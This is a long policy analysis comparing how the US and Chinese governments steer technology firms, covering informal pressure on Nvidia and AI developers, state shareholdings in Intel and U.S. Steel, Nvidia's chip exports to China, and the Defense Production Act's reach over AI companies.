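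The same is true of Nvidia's choice of chief executive. Federal courts can review the final decisions of government agencies, but a phone call from the vice president is not such a decision, and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" for this purpose. Shareholders could sue Nvidia's directors for putting the president's wishes ahead of the company's interests. But courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision, and shareholders would find it hard to show that a decision that raised the share price by 31% had cost them money.

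The law is less clear on requests to delay an AI model. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer might argue that a model or its answers deserve similar protection, but courts have not settled that question. To challenge the request to delay GPT-5.6, OpenAI would also have had to prove that officials coerced it, even though it had said publicly that it agreed to the request.

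A company has a stronger First Amendment claim if officials punish it for criticising them. Anthropic persuaded the California court that officials had done this. But the claim depends on the officials' motive, and a company that gives in quietly has no punishment to challenge.

### Why companies seldom sue

A large technology company deals with the federal government on many matters at once, so it can win a dispute in court and still lose more on another matter. Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's permission to export its best chips. On 16 November, the day Trump first spoke up for Huang, the department announced a rule change that would stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*. Nothing connects the two events, but directors who were thinking of defying the president would have known how much of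 Nvidia's business depended on his officials.

The government also decides whether to oppose a merger. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up the purchase. A pending merger may make a company particularly cautious. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, criticised the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said of the broadcasters that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Nexstar, which needed the commission's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, soon stopped showing Kimmel's programme on its stations. Nexstar denied that the commission had influenced it, and that denial would have been evidence against the company if it had later sued Carr for coercion.

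The president can use tariffs to reward companies as well as to threaten them. In August 2025 he announced a 100% tariff on imported chips at an event where Apple promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and said that companies building in the country would be exempt. Big technology companies mostly left others to challenge his emergency tariffs. The businesses that brought the cases the Supreme Court decided against him in February 2026 included a maker of educational toys and a wine importer. They had much to lose from the tariffs and few other dealings with Washington to protect.

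Companies also try to earn goodwill in advance. Huang told House members that the administration had solicited Nvidia's $25 million donation towards Trump's new White House ballroom. Fakti's *Huang* reports that a White House representative made the request while officials were reviewing the rules on chip exports, and that Huang denied any connection between the two. Even if nobody mentioned chips, a company in Nvidia's position would have reason to say yes, and courts have difficulty dealing with this kind of pressure because no one has to make a threat.

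Lawsuits are also slow, as Anthropic found in California. Huang was out of office for only 11 days, and Nvidia's directors would have had to choose someone before a court had read the first briefs.

### From the 2023 commitments to the White House accord

The mildest form of informal pressure is an invitation to make a public promise. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, protect the models' weights from theft, develop ways to label AI-generated content, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

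The companies kept these promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where secrecy can be sensible, but a promise that outsiders cannot check puts little pressure on a company to keep it.

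On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the first set of promises in 2023, did not sign. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It therefore deals more with how a company supervises itself than the 2023 commitments did. An external auditor could make broken promises easier to detect if the auditor is independent and someone outside the company sees the results.

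The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that ignores it still takes some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might take the same view of a company that advertised its compliance with the accord but did not comply. Shareholders of a listed company could similarly argue that it made false statements to investors. But these laws penalise companies for misleading people, so a signatory could avoid them by openly withdrawing from the accord.

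On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Its vice chair is the Pentagon's Emil Michael. A president can set up such a body alone, but only Congress could give it the power to fine a company or license a model. Its influence comes from the other jobs its leaders hold. In November Trump said he had consulted Clayton and one other official before recommending Huang's return. Michael has a say in what the Pentagon buys. His warning that uncooperative developers could face export controls is hard to reconcile with a voluntary system.

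Michael's warning looks more like coercion under the four Vullo factors than anything known about the Nvidia case does, because he named a consequence that the government had already imposed on Anthropic in June. A developer challenging the warning in court would still have to show that the warning had suppressed someone's speech, and it would be suing officials who could restrict its next model.

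## American government shareholdings and whether the two models are converging

Since 2025 the Trump administration has used pressure and public money to acquire shares in dozens of companies. Some commentators have concluded that American capitalism is becoming more like China's. The terms of some deals support that conclusion, while the terms of others undermine it.

### How Washington came to own 9.9% of Intel

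In August 2025 Trump called on Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign over his past ties to China. Tan went to see him at the White House, and about two weeks after Trump's demand Intel agreed to give the government almost a tenth of the company. Trump told reporters that Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job", according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). Trump said he told Intel, "I think you should pay us 10% of your company" (Fortune, 2025). He has not said that Tan kept his job in return for the shares, but Tan almost certainly saw the connection.

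The government bought its Intel shares with money it had already set aside for the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the agreement of 22 August, $5.7 billion of the $8.9 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel put the average price at $20.47 a share, which was below the market price.

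Trump did not need new money from Congress to acquire the Intel stake, but only in that sense is it true that the country "paid nothing for these shares", a claim reported in eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker*. The government gave up its condition that the grants depend on Intel's progress with its factories. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the deal's closing, five days after the announcement, shows that the government also gave up a share of the cash from the most successful projects and most of its rules about Intel's workforce. It kept some limits, including those on expanding in certain foreign countries and on spending the money on dividends. In some ways, Washington had more say over Intel's factories when it was giving grants than it has as a shareholder.

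The shares carry votes, but the Commerce Department, which holds them, must normally vote as Intel's board recommends. It can vote freely on proposals that would breach the agreement or make it hard for Intel to honour it, and on any that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. A government that wanted to interfere could try to stretch that last exception. It has no board seat and no right to inside information. (Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CNBC three days before the deal that the shares would be non-voting, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).)

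The government also has influence through a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Because Intel's share price is far above $20, this purchase would reduce the value of other shareholders' stakes, so they have good reason to oppose a sale of the factories.

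The government's investment in Intel has been very profitable on paper. Mint reports that the stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a fall in Intel's share price reduced its value to roughly $41 billion.

### A veto at U.S. Steel

The government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives it no claim on profits but much more direct control than it has over Intel. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed approval to buy U.S. Steel because American law lets the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. Trump allowed the purchase in June 2025 after the companies agreed to the golden share. The share lets the government veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026).

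In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick told its chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to veto the plan. There is no equally clear public example of a state-appointed director changing a decision at ByteDance or Alibaba.

### 41 companies or 43 deals

Published totals differ because analysts count different things. The Wall Street Journal, in a tally carried by Mint, counted 43 announced deals involving shares or warrants, including 14 in semiconductors and at least 16 in metals, minerals and other natural resources. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counted 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's list includes U.S. Steel, where the government has a veto but no financial interest, and Lithium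 Americas, a mining company that gave the government warrants in exchange for more time to repay a loan.

We can't tell from either number how many companies the government partly owns. The Journal counted announced deals, and most of those with quantum-computing companies had not closed.

Estimates of the amount committed vary even more. In February 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) put it at about $10 billion, mostly for Intel. The Council on Foreign Relations later put it at around $30 billion. New deals, including $1 billion for IBM, account for some of the increase. The total also depends on whether it includes loans, which many deals combine with shares.

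### The disputed legal basis

Congress authorised the bank rescues of 2008 but has not passed a law covering the current programme as a whole. Some deals still have a clear legal basis. The International Development Finance Corporation, which backs projects abroad, has had express power to buy shares since 2018, and the U.S. Steel golden share came out of an established process for reviewing foreign takeovers.

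The Intel stake is harder to justify. The government can argue that the CHIPS Act gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over the terms of its funding. Critics can reply that Congress voted for grants to build factories and never decided that the government should become Intel's largest shareholder. The critics have the better argument about what Congress intended, but a court might read the secretary's discretion broadly. Intel warned investors that any branch of government could later find all or part of the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

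A court can decide the question only if somebody sues, which may never happen. Intel agreed to the deal, and taxpayers generally cannot sue just because they object to how the government spends money. Intel's shareholders have the most obvious complaint, since the new shares diluted theirs, but they, like Nvidia's shareholders, would struggle to show a loss after the share price rose so much. Congress could investigate or change the law, and the agreement allows the Commerce Department to amend the terms on its own to comply with future federal law.

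### Proposals to take shares in AI developers

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were considering government stakes in leading AI companies. He spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", and said the public would become "a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

The idea seems to have come from OpenAI, which first raised it with the White House more than a year earlier. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which could pay some of its returns to American households. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested a stake of 5%, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Other developers might also give 5%, which in Anthropic's case would have been worth $48.25 billion.

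In the same week as Trump's remarks, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on some economic questions, but their proposals would have very different effects. A donated 5% would give the public some of the profits and leave the founders and investors in charge. With half the votes, the government could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders. If a law confiscated the shares, the companies would probably argue that it took their property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

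A 5% stake could still affect how officials treat a company. In The Wire China, Angela Zhang warns that a government with shares in an AI lab may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition, and may come to see it as too big to fail. OpenAI's finance chief caused controversy in 2025 by suggesting a federal "backstop" for the financing of its computing infrastructure. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June, they risked no government money, but a stake worth $42.6 billion would have given them a financial reason to let the launch go ahead.

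By early December 2026, no frontier developer had announced an agreement to give the government shares. The Financial Times described the talks in July as at an early stage. The plan may need an act of Congress. Trump has also considered a stake in Nvidia. He told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take one but was concerned about legal issues, such as whether the government would be accused of insider trading.

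### The "national champions"

On 15 November The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The next day the Commerce Department announced the first selections in its AI export programme. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that it chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* treats the champions list as part of this programme, while IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* describes the two as separate.

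Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), American officials promote selected consortia to foreign buyers. They may also refer the consortia to federal lenders and give priority to their export-licence applications, but they do not promise a licence, a loan or a sale.

In return, each group must offer a complete package, from chips and data systems to models, security and applications. Normally, at least 51% of the hardware's value should come from the United States, and Americans must own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. Groups may not include companies based in or controlled by China or other "countries of concern". Confusingly, the rules use "National Champion Enterprises" for foreign companies that may supply chips or models for packages sold in their own countries.

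The programme resembles China's list of AI National Champions in name more than in method. China assigned fields to its champions, while the American companies formed their own groups and applied. They submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Neither government requires its champions to give it shares, although American applicants may ask for a federal equity investment.

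### The case for convergence

Greg Ip, a Wall Street Journal columnist, wrote in August 2025 that the United States was moving towards "state capitalism with American characteristics", a hybrid system in which the state guides the decisions of nominally private companies. The later Intel deal made his argument look stronger.

In 2024, AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke used the narrower term "soft nationalisation" for a gradual process in which Washington gains enough control over AI laboratories to protect national security without taking them over. They expected officials to combine several policies as AI became more powerful.

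Cheng and Katzke's description fits AI better than Ip's does. In June 2026 the government took Fable 5 offline and delayed GPT-5.6 without owning any part of Anthropic or OpenAI. The term "state capitalism" fits less well because the government's $30 billion of shares is still less than a tenth of one per cent of the value of America's listed companies. But even that sum can matter in a small industry such as magnet-making, and a stake in one company may influence others. OPB reports that some analysts wondered whether companies would order more chips from Intel to please Trump. A month after the government agreed to invest in Intel, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company, although Jensen Huang said the administration had no part in the deal.

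### The case against

America's governing party has nothing like a party cell inside Intel or OpenAI, so American officials have to rely more than Chinese officials do on what companies choose to tell them.

Companies can also challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. This argument is strong for regulation and purchasing but weaker for shareholdings, because the company has usually signed an agreement and outsiders struggle to bring a case.

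A third objection is that the government often gets shares without control. Intel's agreement supports this objection, but U.S. Steel's does not, and Tan's experience suggests that a president can influence a company before the government owns any of it.

Zhang sees the two governments' moves as different, though she accepts that they look alike at first glance. In her account, Beijing's investment in DeepSeek is part of its platform strategy of coordinating a whole industry, while Washington is debating how the public might share in the wealth of a few AI labs. She warns that the United States could adopt "an old-fashioned version of state capitalism" just as China moves on to a more sophisticated one. China's older approach included semiconductor funds that suffered from corruption and waste.

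Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations supports part of this criticism when he says that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". But Zhang's contrast is too sharp. The Pentagon's loans to ReElement Technologies and Vulcan Elements, whose products include purified materials for magnets, are an attempt to build a supply chain. Beijing's golden shares in ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have more to do with content than with industrial coordination.

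### Five means of control compared

| Means of control | Legal basis | Who can contest it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | US: contracts, some under disputed powers. China: company law and contracts | US: Congress; shareholders with difficulty. China: in practice, hardly anyone | US: sale or a new policy. China: when the state chooses |
| Regulation | US: statutes, sometimes stretched. China: broad laws and party policy | US: the company, though courts review export orders narrowly. China: the company, but rarely in practice | US: a court ruling, a new law or withdrawal. China: mostly when officials change course |
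| Procurement | US: purchasing law and contracts. China: contracts and state plans | US: the supplier, in court. China: the supplier, at the risk of losing favour | Both: the contract expires or the buyer leaves |
| Party organisation | US: none. China: party constitution and Company Law | US: nothing to contest. China: no practical route | US: does not arise. China: no set end |
| Informal pressure | Both: usually none | US: mainly people whose speech it suppresses. China: hardly anyone | Both: the company gives in or officials lose interest |

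The two countries are most alike in their use of informal pressure and, increasingly, of shareholdings with special rights. They still differ most in party organisation. Their regulation has become more similar in one respect, because Washington now sometimes acts before giving its reasons, but an American company still has a realistic chance of getting a judge to review those reasons.

Elections can also end American stakes. The government sold its General Motors shares within five years, at a loss of roughly $10 billion. The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January, and some have already asked for documents about the deals with mining companies. They worry that officials will favour these companies in permit decisions and that the public could lose money if the investments fail. Congress can expose bad deals and refuse to fund new ones, but Trump could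 veto a bill ordering him to sell.

The next president could sell the Intel shares, since the agreement allows public offerings from late August 2026. The U.S. Steel golden share has no expiry date, so it lasts until a president gives it up, and presidents of either party may want to keep its veto over plant closures. A change of government would not necessarily reduce state ownership. Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, wants a much larger share of the AI companies than Trump has proposed.

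## Nvidia's chip sales to China under two governments

Washington and Beijing have both tried to control the sale of Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese companies. This trade is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two systems, because both governments had to restrain companies that wanted to buy or sell the same chips over the same period.

### The H20 and the 15% share

The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. In response, Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia stopped shipping the chip to China and took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

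Jensen Huang then lobbied the president to reverse the decision. He argued that Chinese developers would build AI anyway, and that the United States was better off if they depended on Nvidia's chips and software than if Huawei won their business. Opponents replied that Chinese developers lack computing power most of all, so any good chip helps them catch up. In July, after the ban had lasted about three months, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences.

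In August Trump said that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. He had first asked for 20%. Nvidia told investors later that month that US officials expected "15% or more" but had published no regulation requiring it.

### The H200 and the 25% charge

On 8 December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 chip. It is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025), though two generations behind Nvidia's latest.

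The Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now consider applications to sell the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", an argument close to Huang's.

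Reports differ on what the government receives. Reuters called it a 25% fee, while ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes it as 25% of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff. Legally it is an import tariff, which the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) sets at 25% of the value of certain advanced chips when they enter the United States. That value may differ from the price a Chinese customer pays, so the government's share of the proceeds may be less than 25%.

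Together, the two January measures let the United States collect money on chip exports to China through an import tariff. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and Nvidia could otherwise ship it to China without bringing it to the United States. But the easier licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, and applications to send the chips from another country still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). The chips therefore have to pass through American customs on their way to China. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that leave the country again. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out for these chips.

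### Is it an export tax?

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, which is hard to reconcile with the government's 15% share of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China. The government could not easily have defended the share as a fee, because in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a port charge based on the value of exporters' cargo rather than the services they used. The export-control law also forbids charging for processing licence applications.

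The government has a better defence of the H200 tariff, since the duty is due when the chips arrive and the Constitution allows tariffs on imports. A challenger would reply that the chips enter the country only because the licensing rule routes them through the United States, and that the exemptions leave little to tax except exports. That argument is economically persuasive, but a court might still accept the duty as an import tariff because of its legal form. Nvidia had little reason to sue, because it could have lost its licences if it won.

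### How Beijing discouraged buyers

Chinese officials began to discourage purchases of the H20 within weeks of the American decision to allow its sale again. Most of their instructions are known only from press reports that cite unnamed people.

| Date | Measure | Issued by | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20 | Cyberspace Administration | Yes |
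| August 2025 | Told companies to avoid the H20 or justify buying it | Cyberspace Administration, planning agency and industry ministry, reportedly | No |
| September 2025 | Found in a preliminary ruling that Nvidia had broken antitrust law | Market regulator | Yes |
| September 2025 | Told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D | Cyberspace Administration, reportedly | No |
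| October 2025 | Stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at ports | Customs, reportedly | No |
| November 2025 | Told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips | Agency unclear | No |

Beijing publicly argued from security. The Cyberspace Administration asked Nvidia whether the H20 contained "backdoors" that let outsiders track or disable it, and noted that American legislators wanted to require location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Officials also had an industrial reason, because Chinese chipmakers need large customers to improve and those customers preferred Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had strengthened their case in July by saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

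Chinese developers had practical reasons to keep using Nvidia's chips, which were better for training models and used software their engineers already knew. A company that switched would lose time to American rivals and to domestic ones that stayed with Nvidia.

Beijing repeated the process with the H200. Reuters reported that officials held emergency meetings in December and considered requiring buyers to purchase Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. In January, customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 was not permitted, while other officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026).

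By July, Chinese officials had reportedly agreed to let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200 chips for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors more for running finished models, and DeepSeek had already adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips. The first H200 deliveries came under import licences granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

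### How many chips arrived

Washington approved far more chips than reached Chinese data centres. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to House committee figures in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000. The Pentagon has linked all three companies to China's military.

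Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

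Shipping chips to Hong Kong may have satisfied both governments' rules. American export law treats the city as part of China, so an approved chip could go there under an American licence and still be outside the mainland, as Beijing required. But the figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold them all that quarter, the $2.4 billion would amount to only $4,000 per chip. Either the two people who gave the figure were wrong, or the $2.4 billion excludes much of the stock.

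On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, who was running the company between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, gave no reason, and nobody has reported an American order to stop. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would be enough commercial reason to stop, but Congress was also investigating Nvidia, and the company's directors may have decided that sales to China were no longer worth the political risk.

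### How Chinese companies got around both governments

Chinese companies obeyed the guidance on direct purchases but rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, so the chips never had to enter China. Overseas centres provide roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst's estimate in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Beijing seems to have tolerated this, perhaps because it eased the shortage without letting Nvidia back into the domestic market.

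ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, CNA reports. The cards are less powerful and comply with American export rules. At list prices, the order was worth more than $35 billion. If Beijing allows deliveries on this scale, its attempt to reduce reliance on Nvidia will have failed.

Other buyers turned to the grey market. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington has not allowed it to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Smugglers were evidently getting these servers past American export controls, and probably past Chinese customs too.

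### Leaks in the American controls

*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, describing three ways around American export controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. Unlike the other two, remote access was often legal, because a Chinese company that rented time on chips in Malaysia had not exported anything.

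Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation for possible chip diversion, is a Singapore company that rents out computing power to Chinese firms. Once a server reaches a warehouse in Singapore, the US government depends largely on the seller, the buyer and the local authorities to learn where it goes next. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times. He said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying about the trade. Even if Huang is right about what Nvidia believed, the company earns money on every sale, so it has little incentive to look closely at its customers.

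The government was also slow to use the powers it had. In May the Commerce Department issued guidance on a loophole that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain Blackwell chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, objected that the guidance let the subsidiaries keep chips they already had. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves. AsiaOne reports that his bureau had also held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies because the administration did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The bureau says it applied strict security conditions and kept Congress informed.

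Washington acted on remote access only after Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive became a scandal. The rule, which it announced on 16 November and which took effect three days later, requires data centres abroad to get a licence before they provide significant computing power to Chinese customers. Tencent warned it might need longer to develop its next model, and Alibaba said it could scale back its data-centre plans. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-East Asia. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, although Kress said other customers would take the chips.

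### Which government got its way

Both governments could stop direct sales quickly. Nvidia stopped shipping the H20 as soon as Washington required a licence. Beijing's guidance took a little longer to have an effect, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, even though the United States had allowed the trade again. Nvidia blamed both politics and stronger Chinese competition for the low sales, so the guidance was probably not the only cause.

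Beijing held its position better than Washington once companies objected. Chinese developers won permission to import a limited number of H200s, while Nvidia persuaded Washington to abandon the H20 ban and then to approve a chip six times as powerful. Nvidia succeeded partly because its requests already suited Trump, who wanted revenue and a trade deal with Xi. Beijing also had the easier task, because it had to watch its own ports and a handful of large buyers, while Washington had to track chips around the world.

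The two sides also suffered different losses. Nvidia took its $4.5 billion charge and lost much of the Chinese market, but it had other customers for its newest chips. The American government gained little from its 25% charge, which would have raised at most about $600 million on the quarter's $2.4 billion of sales. Chinese developers lost computing power they could not fully replace. Beijing was willing to accept that loss to protect its chipmakers, but it had counted on foreign data centres to make up part of it. Washington restricted those too in November.

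## Which government can redirect its firms faster in an emergency

Washington and Beijing could both halt Nvidia's direct chip sales quickly, but an emergency may call for much more. During a war or a large cyberattack, officials might want companies to hand over computing power, change how a model behaves or build something new. Both countries have laws for such situations, but neither government is publicly known to have used them to make an AI developer produce anything.

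### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Its strongest powers are in Title I. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Title I lets the president make a company fill the government's orders before anyone else's. An agency that used this power on Anthropic would get the same Claude as other customers, only sooner. Officials use priority orders regularly, including for software.

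Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract. He can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The US government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since. Data centres are plausibly "facilities", so after a cyberattack officials might try to reserve computing capacity for the companies repairing the damage.

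Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order, depending on the order's rating. In an emergency, the U.S. government can shorten that deadline. *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (Federal Register, 2014) sets the minimum response time at six hours if the emergency has already happened and 12 hours if officials are preparing for an imminent one. Delivering the order can take far longer.

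By default, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (2018) also excludes employment contracts. The government could therefore order a developer to serve the military first, but could not use a priority order to stop the developer's engineers from resigning.

The Act is also temporary. Congress had extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A short budget law then moved the date to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). By early December there were no reports of a further extension.

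Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses of the Defense Production Act in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, though they can arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

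A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act for five years but let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 41 to 0. The new condition might not slow a president much, since he can declare a national emergency with a signature.

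### Contract terms and model training

The reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 AI order, which President Trump later rescinded, relied on Title VII, a much milder part of the Act that lets the government gather information. In June 2026, the Trump administration also used the Act without compulsion to set up voluntary agreements among arms makers during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

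Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February was therefore a big step up. Rozenshtein points out that it could have meant either of two demands.

The first was to supply Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on use. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service it sold, and that it offered nobody an unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said neither side's argument was a "slam dunk".

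The government's second possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. The government's case here is weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology, but courts have recently been sceptical when officials claim sweeping powers under vague laws. In 2016 a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although the government relied on a much weaker statute in that case. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech.

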